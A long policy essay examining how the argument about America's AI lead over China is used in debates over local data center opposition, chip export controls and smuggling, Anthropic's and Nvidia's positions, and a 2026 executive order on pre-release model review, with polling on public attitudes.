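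Opposition to local data centers has grown quickly in Heatmap's polls. In August 2025, voters were almost evenly split, with 43 percent in favor of one near them and 42 percent against, according to Common Dreams. Opposition reached 51 percent by February 2026, according to Futurism, and 71 percent by May, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. In August it was 75 percent, including 61 percent who were strongly opposed. That poll reached 2,045 registered voters by text message, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), which also reports that more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers.

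A June poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI laboratories, had very different results. It found 38 percent in favor of a data center near their home and 34 percent against, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). More than a quarter took neither side, compared with 8 percent in Heatmap's May poll, so some of the gap probably comes from how the pollsters handled people with no firm view. The November exit polls were much closer to Heatmap's results. NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent opposed a data center in their community.

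Only a small share of the opponents in Milltown's poll lived near a data center. Axios takes this to mean that data centers have become a target for anger about AI in general. If so, a fair deal on power bills would satisfy some opponents and leave others as angry as before. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centers nationally, they split 40 to 40, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town. Some evidently accept that the country needs data centers but want them built elsewhere.

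On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. That side took about 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80 percent voted to undo four rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. One of the most popular measures, which won 87 percent of the vote in Perry, Ohio, required any very large data center that wanted a tax break to post a bond first, but didn't ban data centers.

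These places had chosen to hold a vote, so they aren't a fair sample of the country. It is also unclear how much the issue mattered in other races. Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that it probably didn't change many votes. In the survey that OpenAI funded, when the pollster asked how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced respondents, 57 percent reported some influence, but only 33 percent did when the pollster first asked whether there had been any.

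### A national ban would affect the race

When one town refuses a data center, the project usually moves to another town, without affecting America's lead in computing power. If nearly every town refuses, there are few places left to build. The race with China is therefore much more relevant to towns' combined decisions than to any single town's decision.

By July 2026, Food & Water Watch had counted more than $130 billion of proposed data center projects defeated and canceled that year. Not all of that computing power is lost, because a developer can propose the same building again in another county. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, from the University of Virginia, gives a similar figure of more than $100 billion stalled or blocked, and treats public support as a resource that America needs to stay ahead, like chips or electricity. This is a substantive use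 of the race with China, and it favors giving residents good answers about their bills, because residents who are ignored could stop the data centers and put America's lead at risk.

A federal moratorium on data centers would affect the US lead over China most directly. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez held a news conference on their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. Sanders said that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" shouldn't make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy, and asked for "serious public debate and democratic oversight". New York has since enacted its own one-year pause.

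An opponent of the federal bill can answer the four questions fairly easily. The lead at stake is in computing power, of which America has roughly seven times as much as China. The bill would stop American companies from adding new buildings while Chinese companies kept adding theirs. If computing power in both countries would otherwise double every year, a one-year pause in America would cut the ratio from 7 to 3.5, and it would stay there after construction resumed. At the same growth rate, a permanent American ban would put China ahead before the end of the third year.

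That growth rate is invented, and the calculation exaggerates the effect, since companies could put newer chips into existing buildings or build in other countries. But a long national ban would still affect the race after any plausible correction. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April that computing power was "the single most important input to winning". He was arguing for export controls, but his premise also counts against a moratorium.

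Food & Water Watch replies that China wants AI in robots and other products, which needs less computing power than the American pursuit of AGI. But China could change its aims while an American ban was in force. The group also says that China can build language models almost as quickly as American companies, even without making them its main goal. If that is true, opponents of the ban have more reason to worry.

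A better reply from the bill's supporters is that some things are worth a smaller lead. Sanders has also called AI an existential risk to the human race, and someone who believes that might accept a ratio of 3.5 in exchange for a year of debate. An opponent who has shown what the ban would do to the lead has made a substantive argument, but he hasn't addressed whether the danger is real or who should pay for the power lines. His position would be stronger if he also offered residents some protection from the costs.

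### Is China behind the opposition?

Some supporters of data centers go further and say that China is behind the objections. Rosen writes that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders. His main evidence is a discussion of AI's dangers that Sanders held at the Capitol in late April 2026, where two Chinese academics spoke. The subject was international cooperation on safety. Sanders had announced the moratorium bill a month earlier, so the event can't have prompted it. Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", but that objection to the speakers isn't evidence of a campaign against data centers.

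The investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary has said that China funds the opposition. According to Food & Water Watch, Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. The group also says he can't have evidence because "evidence of a falsehood can't exist". This argument assumes that his claim is false.

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI, which needs data centers and so had an obvious interest in it. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The company thinks the people behind them worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese for short English comments and comic strips saying that data centers were raising electricity costs for ordinary Americans. Fake accounts then posted the results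 on X, often next to links to real news stories about capacity auctions.

OpenAI named the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon", and the name fits because the operators picked up a complaint that Americans were already making. OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity, and Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reports that the campaign doesn't seem to have worked. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler nevertheless expected the findings to fuel claims of foreign meddling from Republicans and supporters of AI (*OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, 2026).

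In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, published in August, the writer Andy Masley (2026) examines the main claims of Chinese influence on opposition to data centers. He argues that most of them amount to a few ineffective bot farms, critical coverage in Chinese state media, and fringe American groups that receive money from a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. He concedes that such groups, along with many angry locals, have helped block data centers in one or two places, but says all this is "completely dwarfed" by opposition that grew out of American news coverage, social media and ordinary disputes over land.

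Masley describes himself as pro-market and has little sympathy for the backlash, so he isn't defending his own side. His first argument rests only on his memory of his college classmates in 2011, who he thinks would have been furious about an industry like this. The difference in scale is more convincing, because posts that hardly anyone saw can't explain a 29-point rise in opposition in nine months, or action by more than 530 local governments. Nobody can rule out that China has done more, since a well-run covert campaign might escape notice, but people who say it has should be able to point to something that changed as a result.

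### Why the source doesn't settle the objection

Even a much more successful campaign wouldn't show that the objections were wrong. Suppose a fake account run from China says that a grid upgrade will add $10 a month to household bills in Ohio, and a resident asks her utility whether this is true. The answer depends on the cost of the upgrade, the number of customers and the rates the state allows, not on who wrote the post, so an official who tells her that she has repeated Chinese propaganda hasn't answered her question.

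The source of a claim does matter when the claim rests on trust. If an account posing as an American mother says her power bill has doubled, the only evidence is her word, so readers should discount the claim once they know she doesn't exist. Fake accounts can also make a view look more common than it is, which is a reason to rely on polls and votes over posts. Governments have good reason to expose covert foreign campaigns whether or not their claims are true.

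The same reasoning applies to the other side's funding and interests. OpenAI paid for one of the surveys cited here, Milltown advises AI companies, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute has both promoted the dividend and published reports on foreign influence. Those connections are a reason to check how each survey worded its questions and what evidence each report uses. They don't make the dividend a bad idea, just as a Chinese comic strip about power prices doesn't make complaints about those prices wrong.

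## Selling chips to China: do speakers act on the argument?

Someone who tells Congress that America's lead over China is vital should be willing to give something up to protect it. Chip sales are a good test of that willingness, because Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips and American companies can earn billions of dollars by supplying them.

### What conduct can show

Suppose a man warns his neighbors that the river will flood in spring but doesn't buy flood insurance. They may suspect that he doesn't believe his own warning, but he could still be right. If he did buy a policy, they could tell that he was worried, but not whether a flood was likely. They would learn more about that from the snowpack than from his insurance.

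If a company opposes a safety rule because it would help China catch up, and then sells Chinese laboratories something that helps them far more, it probably values the lead over China less than it says. But the rule would shorten that lead by the same amount whether or not the company is sincere. Asking the government to ban sales that only other companies make is also weak evidence of sincerity, because the company gives nothing up.

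Sincerity matters most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as a chip company's statement that it knows of no smuggling. Inconsistency weakens an argument more when the speaker relies on two claims that can't both be true. If an official says the lead over China is too small to survive a week of testing but large enough to survive the sale of half a million advanced chips, one of those claims must be wrong, provided he means the same lead both times.

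### How export controls work

A company that wants to send a controlled chip to China needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse or attach conditions. The bureau classifies chips largely by their performance, and also controls many that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes abroad, because they depend on American technology. Other controls cover chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, can't legally sell them to China.

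For years the controls covered the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet, so a Chinese company could train its models on restricted chips in Malaysia. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

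The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use.

### Why controls may matter more than rules at home

Unlike a domestic safety rule, which slows American developers, export controls slow Chinese developers and have little effect on American ones. Somala and Bye find that the controls restrict the most important ways Huawei could produce more computing power.

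The table uses Scott Alexander's method, applied above to safety rules and copyright payments, to make a rough comparison. It again assumes that America starts with ten times China's compute and a 93-day lead.

| Change | American compute as a multiple of China's | Effect on a 93-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2 percent to American training costs | 9.8 | Less than a day lost |
| China gets 10 percent more compute | 9.1 | About 4 days lost |
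| China's compute doubles | 5 | 28 days lost |
| China loses half its compute | 20 | 28 days gained |

The comparison favors export controls only over domestic rules that would reduce the lead very little. A 30-day wait before each release would shorten the public lead about as much as doubling China's compute would.

Some critics think the export controls have failed. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek either built its R1 model without American chips or got hold of banned ones, and that either way the controls weren't stopping China. But controls can slow a rival without stopping it. A House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. If DeepSeek went to that much trouble, it presumably needed the chips.

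### Why Nvidia and AMD want to sell

In March 2025, when the administration asked for ideas for its AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World. A few months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally persuaded President Trump to lift a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips than if China had none.

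Nvidia's Jensen Huang was still arguing for chip sales to China in April 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that developers who write their software for American chips find it hard to switch, and that every sale Nvidia loses can help pay for Huawei's next chip. Lisa Su of AMD also wants to spread American technology.

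This argument concerns a different lead from the one that export controls protect. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told Axios that he measures success against China by market share. If market share is the lead that matters, Huang and Su can call for American leadership and sell chips to China without contradicting themselves. They would still need to show that the sales help America's market share more than they hurt its lead in computing power, and neither quantified this tradeoff in the remarks quoted here.

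Their mechanism has also worked badly so far. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials were so angry that they told developers not to buy the H20, and China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. When the more powerful H200 began to arrive in August 2026, Beijing was approving imports case by case, and Chinese chips already dominated the market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

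A defender of sales could say that earlier American controls made Beijing distrust American suppliers. Even so, if Beijing lets in only the chips it needs until its own are ready, the sales give China computing power but create little lasting dependence on American suppliers.

### What the administration approved

When the Trump administration reopened chip sales to China in 2025, it planned to take 15 percent of the revenue. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would also allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a chip companies use to train and run advanced models. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications individually. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

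The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, so a tariff on the full amount would have brought in $600 million. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

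Taking a share of the revenue through a tariff does nothing to protect America's lead over China, because chips that endanger that lead are just as dangerous after Nvidia has paid the tariff. And if selling the chips strengthens America, the tariff discourages something useful. It may make sense as a way to raise money or limit the number of chips sold, but then officials should defend it on those grounds.

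Beijing limited the sales more than Washington did. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly seven times the estimated compute of Huawei's Horinger campus.

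In December 2025, between the summit and the new licensing policy, Trump invoked the race with China in his order against state AI laws. If the lead that matters is in computing power, officials were opposing laws like California's, which would reduce it very slightly, while approving chip sales that would reduce it much more. If they meant a lead in market share, the chip sales make more sense, but officials would have to explain how requiring safety reports in California would reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

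The policy has since changed. On 17 November 2026, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. The halt and the rule on foreign data centers make the administration's conduct more consistent with its statements that the lead is vital than it was in January.

### Smuggling, and what Huang told Congress

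Many restricted chips reached China without Washington's approval. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traced likely routes through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

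Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total much higher. They estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power draw of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Part of their public evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping to China. Some of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. The figures also include ordinary servers. The average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia is stronger evidence. It was $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

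Prosecutors have also brought criminal cases, though charges aren't convictions. In the United States, they accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers another American case. According to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers in August 2026 and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure".

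In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. He notes that Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, while lobbying to sell China more chips. Any official who believed him had less reason to fund enforcement.

Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of smuggling some of the chips into China. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The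 affair is a reason to examine what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed, but it is irrelevant to whether chip sales help America.

House members questioned Huang for 12 hours on 1 December. A leading House Republican said afterward that Huang had "recanted" his position on smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Huang also stated his "firm belief" that Nvidia hadn't broken American law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). That could be true even if huge numbers of restricted chips reached China, since a customer can smuggle chips it bought legally.

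The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Like a count of how often a company mentions China, these totals leave out the question being answered. "I don't know" may be a complete and honest answer to a question about a customer's warehouse, but it is much less convincing when the question is about Huang's own decisions.

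Two days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Senator Elizabeth Warren said one of the main questions was how Huang had spent years "putting America's national security at risk" for profit (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's argument for keeping the world on American technology could explain why Nvidia wanted to sell to China, but it would be a deflection if a senator asked whether Nvidia had checked where Megaspeed's servers went.

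### What Anthropic gives up

Anthropic's security chief, Tarun Chhabra, made the opposite case to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies probably produced about a hundred times as many. He urged the government not to allow sales of the H200 to China, but it began licensing them the following month.

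Anthropic doesn't sell chips, so opposing chip sales to China costs it no revenue and could hold back Chinese competitors. Its limits on its own customers are better evidence of sincerity. Since September 2025, it has refused service to companies majority-owned by firms based in China, wherever they operate. Chhabra said the policy put national security ahead of "near-term profit interest", but he gave no figure for the lost business. He also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. That would impose the same loss on Anthropic's rivals, so a self-interested company could make the request as well as a sincere one.

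Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible futures. In one, the US government stops chips from being smuggled to China, limits Chinese access to foreign data centers and curbs "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use fake accounts to collect an American model's outputs and train on them. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models in 2028. In the other, the government doesn't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

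The paper answers the first two of the four questions well. It distinguishes model intelligence from adoption, worldwide sales and political stability, and treats intelligence as the most important. In its account, more compute lets laboratories run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms and then better models.

The 12-to-24-month figure is harder to accept because Anthropic doesn't show how it was calculated. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. By the method in the table, going from seven times to 11 would lengthen a 93-day lead to only about 115 days. Most of the remaining months would have to come from stopping distillation and from AI that speeds up its own development. Both might matter a great deal, but Anthropic doesn't estimate how much either would contribute.

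### The charge of dogma

In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares the paper to religious doctrine. He lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded and accuses Anthropic of using a state of emergency "for its own purposes". The paper's urgency depends on the claim that powerful AI will arrive within about two years. Ding notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and that the date is now 2028.

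That is a little unfair, because Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast. Ding's point about how slowly armies and businesses take up new technology is stronger. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI spreads that slowly, a lead of several months in models is less important, and there is more reason to worry that controls will push China to build its own chip industry.

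Anthropic could reply that some capabilities, such as Mythos Preview's skill at finding vulnerabilities, don't need to spread through a whole economy to matter. Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic also says that China was spending heavily on its own chips years before the export controls, so lifting them wouldn't make Beijing stop.

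Ding's most important objection is about safety. He isn't convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he says tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper precautions and make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic supports cooperating with China on safety and thinks a stronger position would make that cooperation more productive.

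Both effects are plausible, but a longer lead over China would not reduce the pressure American laboratories put on one another. A company two years ahead of Moonshot might still hurry a release because a competitor in San Francisco was two weeks behind. The lead would make models safer only if someone used the extra time for safety, and a domestic rule is one way to ensure that.

Ding also says that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, isn't the right company to complain about distillation. This is awkward for Anthropic, but it is another argument from consistency. It may affect how much sympathy the company deserves, but not how much distillation shortens the American lead.

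### Using the race to ask for more regulation

Export controls are some of the strictest regulations that any American AI company faces. Anthropic cites the race with China to ask for more of them, while Nvidia has cited it to ask for fewer. The argument depends on which lead a speaker means, because controls that protect American laboratories' lead in computing power can reduce American chipmakers' sales.

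The race with China can also be used to argue for safety standards at home. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for AI governance, told the Axios summit that America's effort would falter if businesses and consumers didn't trust its safety framework. Chhabra proposed voluntary standards under which developers would test models before release and publish the results, partly because he expected allied countries to prefer American models whose developers disclosed the risks. Greater trust could help America keep its lead, but that lead would be in worldwide sales, and neither speaker estimated how many customers the standards would win.

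Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to slow down depends on combining the two kinds of rule. The table shows roughly whether they could offset each other. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's compute. If better enforcement cut off those chips, the public lead would grow by nearly 28 days, so a 30-day wait before each release would leave America about where it started. No government is likely to stop every smuggler, but an official who rejects the wait because of China should be at least as worried about the chips.

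## What the argument has done to regulation

An official can cite China when rejecting a rule even if the rivalry had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a lobbyist tells a senator that the testing requirement in her bill would help China, and she drops it the next day. The argument may have persuaded her, but she may already have known she was short of votes, or the lobbyist's employer may be her largest donor.

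To show that the argument changed the bill, a researcher would want evidence that she heard it before she made up her mind and that she gave it as a reason in private as well as to reporters. The change should also match the argument. If she was worried about delay, she should have shortened the test, and moving it to another agency would suggest some other motive. The hardest question is whether the bill would have changed anyway, because warnings about China often come with campaign money, a general dislike of regulation and personal appeals from friends.

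Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws warned about China, and the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it, so the argument alone doesn't guarantee success. But it can also have effects that are hard to detect, because officials who expect the objection may write a weaker rule from the start, leaving no stronger draft to compare it with.

### From 19 May to 2 June 2026

The best-documented case is an executive order that President Trump refused to sign on 21 May 2026 and then signed, with few changes, 12 days later. Alarm over Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking skills, led to the order. According to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street executives about the model. Officials then spent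 weeks drafting an order that would let developers volunteer their most capable models for review before release.

Trump's supporters disagreed about how strict the review should be. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release.

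David Sacks had left his White House post in March but still advised the president. Officials briefed him on the draft order early in the week of the planned signing. He told them he could accept it, though he wanted a shorter review, according to a Washington Post report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026). Companies received a summary of the order on Tuesday 19 May.

On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of five companies to a ceremony the next afternoon. Sacks began raising concerns that night. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) quotes a senior White House official who said that Sacks phoned Trump on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying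 to Washington.

Trump told reporters he hadn't liked "certain aspects" of his AI executive order. He said America was leading China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026).

It is less clear who else influenced him. *Silicon override* names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the technology leaders who warned Trump that the review could inhibit AI development, and Semafor also reports that they helped persuade the White House. Musk called the claim false. He said that he still didn't know what was in the order and that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had spoken to Trump only afterward, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

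The reported timings don't show whether the conversations caused the postponement. Axios places the conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, while *Silicon override* puts Trump's calls with Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon. Trump explained the postponement to reporters on Thursday morning, so an afternoon call couldn't have caused it, though it might have made the order harder to revive. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because several news organizations describe his call and none reports a denial. But most of that evidence comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have resented being surprised.

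### Sacks's reasons

Sacks told Trump that government reviews could slow innovation and make America lose the AI race to China. He also said that companies were already cooperating, that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice, that it could hold up small updates, and that a future administration might abuse it. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that minor updates wouldn't have to wait and that the order wouldn't bind a future administration. The second point is true, but a later president could also write a stricter order even if Trump didn't sign this one.

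Some officials argued for the review by saying that without it, China could manipulate the new models to attack the United States. Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism* describes a group led by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that wanted "greater barriers" around models like Mythos because they feared China would take the technology. Concern about China therefore can't by itself explain why Trump sided with Sacks.

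Trump's remark passes the fourth question, because reporters wanted to know why he had postponed the order and he told them. He didn't say which lead he meant, how a voluntary review would shrink it, or by how much.

### What changed in the text

On Monday 1 June, Trump, Sacks and White House staff discussed the order again. Trump signed it the next day without a ceremony. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two and found only two notable differences, shown in the first two rows of the table (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

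| | Draft, May | Signed order, 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| How the government's standards institute takes part | Through its own director | Through the Commerce Secretary |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who leads in deciding which models qualify | National Security Agency | National Security Agency |
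| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Who leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Treasury |

Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* gives Sacks more credit. It reports that he secured the 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and that he and another adviser pushed for the clause ruling out licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary and had that clause, so calling off the ceremony can't have produced either. He may have won them during the drafting. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he praised the signed order on 2 June because it "expressly forbids" new licensing,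 but the draft he had helped to stop also did that.

The shorter window matches his argument about speed. It also matches what companies wanted, since they had already asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14. The cancellation probably gave them more leverage in a negotiation already under way.

### Whether 60 days could matter

Neither Trump nor Sacks is on record estimating how much of the lead a 90-day review would use up, but a rough estimate is possible. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models that spring at about four months. If American developers had held every finished model for the full 90 days, the public lead would have fallen to about one month. A 30-day hold would have left about three months. With the 93-day gap that Raschka measured in December, a 90-day hold would have left about three days.

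Sixty days is therefore a large share of the public lead, and someone could have used that fact to make a substantive argument for the shorter window. But the figures are upper limits. The order says "up to" 30 days, no company has to take part, and it covers only models with advanced cyber skills. A company that shared a model while finishing its own tests might lose no time, and it could keep using the model for research while it waited.

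Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the order in *AI Governance by Phone Call* but accepted that a 90-day window was "a real cost", partly because a developer that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who doubted that the government had enough capacity and noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. The government might have had to examine all six at once.

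A better security reason to shorten the review, absent from all the reported conversations, was that a long review would delay the organizations that protect critical infrastructure. The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts the government's access before release to "other trusted partners", the organizations that get early access to fix weaknesses in that infrastructure. News stories mostly describe the window as a wait before public release. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of an open Chinese model with similar abilities. If the government had first kept Mythos Preview to itself for 90 days, those organizations' head start would have fallen from about five months to about two, whereas a 30-day review would have left them about four.

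### Other explanations for the cancellation

One person familiar with the decision told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". That dislike could explain why he was receptive to Sacks, but he signed nearly the same text less than two weeks later. Another source questioned why the Treasury would lead on software flaws, but that complaint can't have been decisive, because the Treasury kept the role.

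Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was partly because several chief executives could not attend at short notice. This could explain why Trump postponed a ceremony, but not why the review became 60 days shorter. Sacks, Musk and the major AI companies are also important political donors. *Silicon override* quotes Trump calling the order a possible "blocker" while he talked about what AI does for the American economy, a concern he could have had even if China had no AI industry.

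In the days around the signing, the argument about China probably helped delay a voluntary order by 12 days and may have helped shorten the review. Sacks's access to the president by phone on Thursday morning seems to have mattered more. The officials who wrote the draft must have known the argument well, since their text opened with a refusal to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation, and they still recommended the order.

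The argument may have had a larger effect before the draft existed. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the drafters expected people to call the order a back-door licensing scheme and wrote a denial into it. A former federal official told the news site CyberScoop that the administration's early tone had been "no institution of guardrails", which left it without good words to describe the testing it now wanted (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*). Years of saying that America would lose its lead if it adopted safety rules may have made a mandatory review hard to propose. But a president who simply disliked regulation would have had much the same effect on his staff.

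By June, supporters of the review were also citing American leadership. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to ensure that America "remains the global leader in AI innovation". Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI". Less than two weeks before the order was signed, the goal of staying ahead had been a reason to reject it.

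### What voters choose when asked

Polls show little sign that politicians persuade the public by mentioning China. In 2025 Gallup asked American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent chose the rules, including 79 percent of Republicans, and 9 percent chose speed.

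Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt helped start to keep America ahead, so the sponsor had no obvious interest in getting that result. The same survey found that 79 percent of Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most people evidently want both the lead and the rules.

Unlike Gallup, the polling firm Change Research named China in its question when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead, and that more Republicans favored this than opposed it. His article doesn't give the percentages, so the majority could be narrow. The firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters found majority support both for stricter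 rules and for slowing China's AI development.

The AI Policy Institute, which is linked to advocacy for AI safety, asked the poll question closest to the choice Trump had just made. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, about a week after he signed the order. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22 percent (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)). They preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by an even wider margin, 78 percent to 8 percent, but the wording favored the standards. That option promised guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal acts on users.

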